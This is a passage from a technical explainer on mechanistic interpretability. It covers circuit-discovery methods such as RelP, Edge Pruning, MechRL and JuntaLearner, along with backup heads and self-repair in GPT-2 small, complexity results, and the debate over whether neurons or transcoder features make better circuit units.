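| Activation function | x times a gate that depends on x | Freezes the gate |
| Attention | A weighted sum of information from several positions | Freezes the weights |
| Product of two signals | x times g | Halves the gradient to each |

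These rules conserve attribution, which means that the scores in each layer add up to the same total. Once the program has frozen the other factors, each operation is a weighted sum. Take y = 2a + 3b with a = 1 and b = 2, so that y = 8. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 for a and 6 for b, which add up to 8. The same calculation gives the wrong total for a product. If y = x · g with x = 2 and g = 3, then y = 6, but x and g each get a score of 6, which adds up to 12. Halving both scores corrects the total. When every step preserves the total, the scores in each layer add up to the final metric, except for what constant terms such as biases contribute. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently and applied it to single neurons, prove this.

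Individual scores can still be wrong when the total is conserved. If x stays at 2 while g falls from 3 to 0 on the corrupted prompt, their product falls by 6, but RelP gives g a score of only 3. Conservation is also guaranteed only for activation times gradient on a single prompt. When RelP uses the difference between two prompts, the corrupted run has its own gates and attention weights, so the layers' totals may differ.

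For the saturated unit, whether freezing gives the correct score depends on the corrupted value. At v = 3, min(v, 1) equals v times a gate of 1/3. Freezing the gate makes the slope 1/3, so if the corrupted value is 0, one backward pass gives the correct effect of 1. If the corrupted value is 2, the unit is saturated on both prompts and corrupting it has no effect, but the frozen slope still gives a score of 1/3.

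| Method | Clean v = 3, corrupted v = 0 | Clean v = 3, corrupted v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean end | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted end | 3 | 0 |
| Average gradient along the path | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen gate | 1 | 1/3 |

This trade has mostly worked well in real models. Jafari and colleagues compared EAP-style scores and RelP with actual patching on 100 indirect object prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for EAP-style scores and 0.956 for RelP. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for integrated gradients. They also report that RelP outperformed other attribution methods on a public benchmark.

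The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention blocks. Freezing the attention weights may be part of the reason, since it hides one of the main ways heads work. The four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" do so by changing the name movers' attention weights. RelP can trace what a name mover copied from "Mary", but it assigns these four heads no credit for making the name mover attend there. A RelP circuit therefore describes how information flowed once the attention pattern was fixed, but doesn't explain the pattern itself.

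### Turning scores into a circuit

A scoring method assigns a number to every edge or unit, but researchers still have to choose which ones to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the k with the highest scores. Researchers usually rank by absolute value, because ranking by signed value would discard parts that work against the right answer, which are also part of the model's computation.

The top k edges may not form a connected circuit. Suppose an edge from B to D scores 0.5, while D has five outgoing edges that score 0.1 each. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps the edge into D but drops every edge out of it, so what B sends to D can't reach the output. Hanna and colleagues remove such dead ends after selection. They also remove parts that have lost all their inputs, since these would run entirely on corrupted values.

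A greedy search keeps the circuit connected to the output as it builds it. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a part already in the circuit. However, it can't add a strong edge that lies behind a weak one until it has added the weak one. Hanna and colleagues preferred greedy selection to taking the k highest-scoring edges because it gave more faithful circuits.

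To choose a circuit's size, researchers often set a target for how much of the model's behaviour the circuit must preserve on its own. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual method, which averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches the target, generally at least 80%. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1–2% of the edges, and Khadka aimed for 90%. These targets are conventions that don't correspond to any boundary in the model, and a circuit that reaches 80% may lack edges that one reaching 90% would include.

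Averaging scores over prompts also affects which units rank highest. A unit that scores 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 1, which puts it ahead of a unit that scores 0.9 every time. Li and Subramani instead take the top K% of units for each prompt, with K between 1 and 30, and keep those that appear in at least a chosen share of the prompts, such as half. This rule would favor the second unit and drop the first, however high its occasional scores. Rai and colleagues object to averaging because it can merge different mechanisms into a single circuit.

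Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by keeping the score of every edge in a "soft circuit". Sun compares two soft circuits by how similarly they rank the edges, which works well for testing whether a model treats two kinds of addition problem alike. But this method doesn't produce a small diagram that a person could read. When Sun needed one for Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges, Sun kept only the top 200.

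Even perfectly accurate scores can lead to a bad circuit. In the network that outputs the larger of a and b, noising either unit alone has no effect, so both score 0. A rule that drops low-scoring units removes both and destroys the output. ACDC would keep one of them, because it measures the effect of each deletion after making the earlier ones.

### Learning which edges to keep

Another way to account for interactions is to adjust all the edges together. Bhaskar and colleagues do this with Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The receiving part gets

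z · (clean value) + (1 − z) · (corrupted value)

from that edge, so z = 1 keeps the edge and z = 0 replaces it with its corrupted value. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks. The training objective combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target, which rises during training.

A mask of 0.4 would be hard to interpret, so Bhaskar and colleagues add random noise to the masks and stretch their range to between −0.1 and 1.1. They then clip the values to between 0 and 1, which leaves many masks at exactly 0 or 1. After training, the program rounds the remaining values to 0 or 1, for example with a threshold of 0.5. They also added a mask for each whole component, because it was hard to reach very small circuits by training edge masks alone.

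On a version of the indirect object task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the next-best method's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers. In CodeLlama-13B, it found two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions, one from prompts with instructions and the other from prompts with worked examples. The circuits used about 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,500, and matched the full model's performance. Each performed well on the other's prompts, and the larger one contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges.

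The method needs a lot of memory because the program has to store the output of each earlier part separately. An ordinary transformer keeps only the running sum of these outputs in the residual stream, but with masks, every part receives a different mixture of them. Bhaskar and colleagues spread the work for CodeLlama over several GPUs.

Training may also find a subgraph that can do the task but isn't the one the model uses. Conmy and colleagues tested this with an older method that learns masks for whole components. They ran it on networks whose trained weights they had reset, which should contain no circuit for the task. The method still improved its objective to some extent, and they concluded that it was somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. They didn't test Edge Pruning, which came later, but it optimises its masks in much the same way.

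Joint training doesn't recover redundant parts either. In the larger-of-two network, dropping one unit leaves the output correct and makes the circuit smaller, so the penalty favours keeping only one. Any method that looks for the smallest subgraph with the right output has the same problem.

### Reusing a search on new behaviours

All of these methods start a new search for each behaviour. With MechRL, Khadka tries to learn a search procedure once and reuse it. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a small network, called a policy, to prune the graph of GPT-2 small.

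The full graph is too large for the policy, so EAP-IG first picks the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy receives information about these edges, such as their scores, layers and types, along with how faithful the current circuit is. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. After each cut, one run of the model measures the faithfulness f, which is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 if they are no better than with every edge cut. The reward for a step is the change in

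Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, τ is now the target faithfulness, and w and λ are weights. Cutting 30 edges raises the first term by 0.01w. The second term is zero until f falls below the target, and then λ makes it expensive.

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of the indirect object, greater-than and Python tasks. The policy then pruned circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. Faithfulness was 0.997 for choosing a gendered pronoun but 0.826 for a simple syllogism. A further 80 rounds of training on each new behaviour raised the syllogism score to 0.92 and cut its circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Policies trained from random weights for 200 rounds still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. This comparison is the best evidence that the original policy learned something general about pruning.

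The circuits also contained most of the components that earlier researchers had identified, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graph has only 158 nodes and a random choice of several hundred edges would touch nearly all of them. Khadka's other control is more convincing, because random subgraphs of the same size had a faithfulness of about 0.

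MechRL does not find smaller circuits than the older methods or use less computation. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9, for five of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. Khadka ran EAP-IG once with the logit difference and once with KL divergence, and the table shows the better result. The two syllogism and capital-city results for MechRL include the extra training.

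| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG with greedy selection | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 |

Running the trained policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, fewer than ACDC needs. But the extra training adds about 40,000 passes for each new behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka claims no overall saving and presents the result as showing that a search procedure can transfer.

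MechRL also depends on EAP-IG's first selection, because the policy cannot find an important edge that is not among the 3,000. Khadka left out induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a pool of about 16,000 edges. Within the 3,000 edges, the policy does improve on the scores it receives. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept had scores too low for a top-k circuit of the same size, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours.

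### Why no method guarantees the smallest circuit

These algorithms take shortcuts partly because the problem is hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of it are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. One version is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input.

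This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but no algorithm can find a circuit in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs belongs to a higher complexity class, because even checking a proposed circuit means showing that it matches on every one of them.

Finding the smallest circuit remains intractable even in shallow networks. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose relative size comes arbitrarily close to it. Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and a small set to patch.

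A more modest goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. An algorithm can do this easily by deleting neurons one by one until the output changes, then restoring the last one. The resulting circuit works and depends on that neuron, but it may also include any number of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why its results are often useful but contain superfluous parts, and why they can fail on inputs outside the test set.

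These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that every trained network is hard to analyse. Training might produce networks whose structure makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their results apply to searches among the neurons of a transformer, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, but are less relevant to searches over a graph of a few hundred components.

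Finding a circuit that only has to work on known inputs is NP-complete, so researchers can translate the problem into logical satisfiability, which solvers often handle well despite the difficulty of the worst case. Some questions about redundancy are also manageable. Given a set of suspect neurons, an algorithm can determine whether the output would stay the same no matter which k of them were removed, and the computation required grows steeply only with the size of that set.

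## Backup components and effects that appear only jointly

When researchers score the parts of a network one at a time, a part that produces the output by itself may get a misleadingly low score, because a second part takes over as soon as they remove the first. Philosophers who study causation call this preemption.

### Two rock-throwers and a backup unit

In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. Yet her throw fails an obvious test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

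Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. Under his definition, X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if X had been different and those variables had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
3. X contains nothing superfluous.

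The variables that keep their actual values are called witnesses. For Suzy's throw, the witness is whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It did not, and if we hold that fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No witness makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

A network can have the same structure. Let the input signal be s = 1, and let

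a = s, b = s(1 − a), and y = a + 0.8b

Unit a is the primary and unit b is its backup. Removing a unit means setting it to 0.

| Intervention | a | b | Output y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove a and hold b at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit a supplies the entire output, but removing it costs only 0.2. Its full effect appears only if b can't respond.

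### Self-repair in language models

The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit behave somewhat like b. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

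Real backups are less dormant than b, though, since these eight already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four that most resemble name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other heads behaved more like backups. Removing head 2 in layer 10, for example, caused a drop of 0.05 with the name movers intact and 0.31 without them.

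Larger models also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the top answer's logit. Later attention layers contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models develop backup components because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

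In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models while the models processed ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. On average the repair was partial, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

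Much of this repair did not involve a backup component. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling before the logits enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offset 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found neurons that routinely cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

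Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from this kind of standing opposition. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, and varied these neurons' signal by degrees instead of deleting it. A later unit that switches on when the signal fails should show a flat response and then a jump. Most of the units they tested followed a straight line instead:

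contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it is fully reversed. The values own and γ are constants for each unit. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the unit supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, all with negative slopes.

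This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on these tasks, but it doesn't rule out backups. With s = 1, unit b contributes 0.8(1 − a), or 0.8 − 0.8a, which is also a straight line with a negative slope. In the intact model, a gradual backup contributes nothing, while a neuron that cancels part of the signal makes a negative contribution.

### Why scores for single parts do not add up

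Removing a alone lowers the output by 0.2 and removing b alone doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 1. A joint effect is superadditive when it exceeds the sum of the separate effects, as it does here, and subadditive when it is less than that sum. In the network that outputs the smaller of two units' values, the joint effect is subadditive, because removing either unit or both lowers the output by 1.

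The difference is the interaction between the two parts:

I(a, b) = cost(a, b) − cost(a) − cost(b) = 1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.8

The joint effect of a larger set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. A circuit of 26 heads contains about 67 million such groups, and the scores of the individual heads don't determine any of their interaction terms.

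In GPT-2 small, the sum of the heads' scores does not measure a circuit's effect, because removing heads together can do more or less damage than the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large subadditive effect in the same task. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, rather than the 6.19 expected from adding the two figures. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working, but push towards the wrong name when it is removed.

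If researchers already know the primary parts, they can search for backups directly. Gong and colleagues remove the primary parts and then measure how much more damage removing each remaining head does than it did in the intact model. For example, removing b does 0 damage while a is present and 0.8 once a is gone. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement that tests one part of the intact model at a time.

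In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a random backup head above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

### Averaging over sets and witnesses

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to account for backups without knowing the primary parts in advance. Their witness-integrated set effect (WISE) adapts Halpern's witnesses to activation patching. Let M be a set of heads, and let W be a set of heads downstream of M. The noising version is based on

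effect(M; W) = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M = corrupted, W = clean)

The researchers corrupt every head in M and pin the witnesses W to their clean values, so the witnesses cannot compensate. All other parts respond as usual. WISE is the average of this effect over many choices of M and W. In the toy network, if b is a witness with probability p, the average effect of removing a is

(1 − p) × 0.2 + p × 1 = 0.2 + 0.8p

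Halpern's definition requires only that some witness set reveal the dependence, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose averaging over sampled sets instead. They acknowledge that sampling may miss a rare witness set, or that averaging it with many sets that reveal nothing may hide its effect. Suppose ten backups could each replace *a* on their own. Only pinning all ten would reveal *a*'s full effect, and if each were pinned with probability 1/2, all ten would be pinned in one sample out of 1,024 on average.

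Averaging over witnesses produced the reversal described earlier for GPT-2 small, where the name movers' score rose from 0.14 to 1.16 and the backups' fell from 0.74 to 0.60. The toy network explains why the name movers scored low without witnesses, but not why the backups scored high, since removing b has no effect there. The real backups probably scored high because they contribute somewhat to the intact model's output and mostly come after the name movers, which therefore can't compensate when the backups are removed.

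Estimating WISE separately for each head takes too many runs in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, a program that learns which sets are worth scoring:

1. *Start with equal weights.* Each attention head gets a trainable number that controls how likely the program is to select it. All the numbers start at 0.
2. *Sample sets.* The program adds random noise to the numbers and selects the k heads with the highest totals. It repeats this to get several sets.
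3. *Pin witnesses.* For each set, the program can hold some downstream heads at their clean values. The researcher chooses what share to pin, such as none, half or all of them.
4. *Score the sets.* The program corrupts the selected heads and measures how far the logit difference falls.
5. *Update the numbers.* Gradients adjust the numbers to make damaging sets more likely. Selecting a head is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation.
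6. *Shrink the sets.* When the leading heads stop changing, or the steps for this size run out, the program lowers k. In GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1.
7. *Rank the heads.* The program adds up each head's gradients from the whole run, after putting the steps on a common scale and capping unusually large values. The top ℓ heads form the circuit of size ℓ.

Ablating a large set of heads may remove both a name mover and its backup, which exposes their joint effect without any pinning. Ablating smaller sets then helps separate the heads that caused the damage from those that were only in the same set.

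### Kill, net and the results

To test the rankings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour each circuit preserves on its own, and also what happens when they remove it. Their measure of necessity, *kill*, compares the damage from corrupting the circuit with the damage from corrupting every head:

kill = (Y(clean) − Y(circuit corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(all heads corrupted))

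Kill can exceed 1. With the figures above, the 26-head circuit would score 4.75/3.68, or about 1.3. A circuit might also get a high score because it contains heads that many tasks need. A second measure, *net*, subtracts this collateral damage:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit's kill is 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The −0.2 counts as 0, so the average collateral damage is 0.1 and net is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

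The experiments tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences and tracking which box holds which object. The table shows averages over all 15 model–task combinations, with extra weight on small circuits. The rankings from single-head patching, EAP and EAP-IG use signed scores, which did better here than absolute values. Matryoshka Attribution is another trained method, but its training patches everything outside the circuit.

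| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The tuned results overstate JuntaLearner's performance, because they use the highest-scoring setting for each task and measure. With one setting per model, it beat the gradient-based methods but performed about as well as patching heads one at a time. Its advantage over single-head patching is speed on large models. On Llama's slowest task, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for single-head patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than single-head patching.

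Witnesses contributed little to these results. None of the three default settings pins any heads, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Starting with large sets and shrinking them did help in all three models. These tests may understate the value of witnesses for explaining the intact model, because kill measures the damage when every other head can compensate.

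### What pinning measures

The main experiments consider only attention heads, both as parts of the circuit and as witnesses. Much of the self-repair described above comes from MLP neurons and normalisation, which can compensate even if the program pins every eligible head.

The scores also depend on how the researchers sample. Unit a scores 0.2 if they never pin b, 0.6 if they pin b with probability ½, and 1 if they always pin it. Nothing about the network determines which probability is right.

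Pinning also creates states that no input would produce. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) raises this objection to the standard treatment of the rock-throwers, which considers a case where Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, even though the model assumes he never misses. Likewise, no input to the toy network gives s = 1 with a and b both at 0, though ordinary patching creates impossible states too.

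Whether a pinned score describes the intact model depends on what the pinned part was doing there. Unit b's clean value is 0, so pinning it just keeps it inactive, and a's score of 1 correctly reflects that a supplied the whole output. Now replace b with a neuron that cancels part of the signal:

n = −0.7a, and y = a + n

Removing *a* lowers the output from 0.3 to 0. If *n* stays fixed at −0.7, however, removing *a* lowers the output to −0.7, a drop of 1. This drop is more than three times the intact output because *n* still subtracts 0.7 even though the signal it offset is gone.

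In the intact GPT-2 small, the backup heads as a group contribute to the right answer, while two other heads oppose it. One of these two, head 7 in layer 10, depends on the name movers. Removing it from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it after the name movers lowers the difference by 0.27. Pinning such a head to its clean value preserves its opposition after the name movers are removed. Some of the name movers' pinned score of 1.16 may therefore reflect this remaining opposition rather than a contribution that the backups would otherwise have replaced.

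## Which parts a circuit should be made of

The choice of unit for patching and attribution affects how small a circuit can be and whether anyone can describe its parts. Attention heads and MLP blocks are few, but each has many functions. MLP neurons are much finer units, but for several years most researchers thought they were too entangled to study and trained sparse dictionaries of learned features instead. Several studies from 2026 argue that this was a mistake.

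### The case against neurons

The usual argument has three steps:

1. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.
2. They do so because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.
3. Researchers therefore have to learn a better set of units before they can find readable circuits.

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the same study, a rater scored neurons from a one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what a neuron did.

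Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, worked on some of the early studies that made neurons seem unsuitable as parts of a circuit, but he now thinks the field misread those neurons. A well-known polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

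*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to neurons that come to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

Neurons in many recent models can take negative as well as positive values, and the two signs, or poles, can have different meanings. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to cats and cars can usually find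 something the two have in common, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs.

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

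f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−½, √3/2), f3 = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. Suppose later layers detect each concept by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and setting negative results to 0. If only the first concept is present, its detector gives 1, and the other two give max(0, −½) = 0. If the first two are present, their detectors each give only ½, and if all three are present, the directions cancel and every detector gives 0. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together. Bricken and colleagues argue that most useful concepts are rare enough for a network to determine which combination produced its activations. In this example, each neuron helps represent at least two concepts, so neither neuron would be easy to label.

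Cammarata objects that the original evidence for superposition in vision models is flawed. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from that combination. He now says that no later neurons do this, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

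He also trained modified versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after he made changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than stranger mixtures. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of neurons made InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret, although it rests largely on his judgment of what is interpretable and doesn't show whether the same is true of language models.

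Even if language models use superposition, a trained dictionary may not recover the concepts they use. Arora and colleagues point out that a dictionary reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and that researchers have to train a new one for each stage of the model's training they study. A dictionary can also split one concept among several features, or absorb part of a general concept into a more specific feature. A feature for words that begin with S might then fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

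The argument also assumes that a unit needs a single meaning across all inputs, but a circuit may only have to explain the model's prediction on one prompt. A neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text isn't ambiguous in a sentence that contains no Korean.

### Attribution graphs built from transcoders

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The method replaces neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and every later one, so one feature can stand in for a chain of similar neurons in successive layers.

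Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks produces a *replacement model*. It is only a rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest dictionary chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular prediction, the researchers therefore build a second version that is exact for one prompt:

1. *Freeze the attention.* They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights and the divisors it used for normalisation. These stay constant in the replacement.
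2. *Add the errors.* At each layer and token, they calculate the difference between the MLP block's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as an *error node*.
3. *Draw the edges.* With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's input before its own nonlinearity is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from s to t is the activation of s times the fixed weight between them.
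4. *Prune.* They estimate each node's influence on the output, including through indirect paths, and discard the least influential nodes and edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

An error node makes the total correct without explaining it. Suppose the true output along some direction is 10 and two active features supply 4 and 3. The error node supplies the remaining 3, but it has no incoming edges, so the graph can't show which earlier parts of the model produced that 3. If error nodes carry much of the signal, the graph may omit computation that the model's reasoning depends on. Freezing the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained, as in RelP.

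Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from these successes. Interventions on the original model supported the Dallas graph, so it is good evidence about the Dallas prompt, but not that a graph for a new prompt is likely to be as clear.

### Interference weights

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt. It would be more useful to read the connections between features once and get a description that applies to every prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that Anthropic turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid a problem with this approach.

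When one feature writes to the residual stream and another reads from it, the dot product of their write and read directions is the *virtual weight* between them. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. Many pairs of features therefore have substantial virtual weights that do nothing useful, called interference weights.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives specific examples of interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. It correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.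 The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh it.

This example doesn't depend on a learned dictionary, because input and output tokens are part of the model. It therefore shows directly that superposition occurs in the residual stream of a small trained model. It doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic, because neurons that each represent a single feature could still interfere with one another through a narrow residual stream.

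To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the model's loss, the average error of its next-token predictions, rises when they remove the weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var(a)]

Here a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits, Var is the variance of those changes weighted by each token's probability, and E averages over the training text. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's logit and doesn't change the others. If the token's probability is p, the variance is 4p(1 − p). The effectiveness is then 0.5 when p is 0.5, but about 0.0002 when p is 0.0001. A large weight, like the one from "IN" to "utions", can therefore have almost no effect if the token is improbable.

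The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but a weight's raw size was a poor guide to helpfulness. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

However, removing interference didn't make the model readable. Expressing its 2.9 million parameters as virtual weights had produced about 331 million virtual weights, and 47.6% of a random sample were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers probably need a better set of units than the tokens and transcoder features they used.

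### Circuits made of neurons

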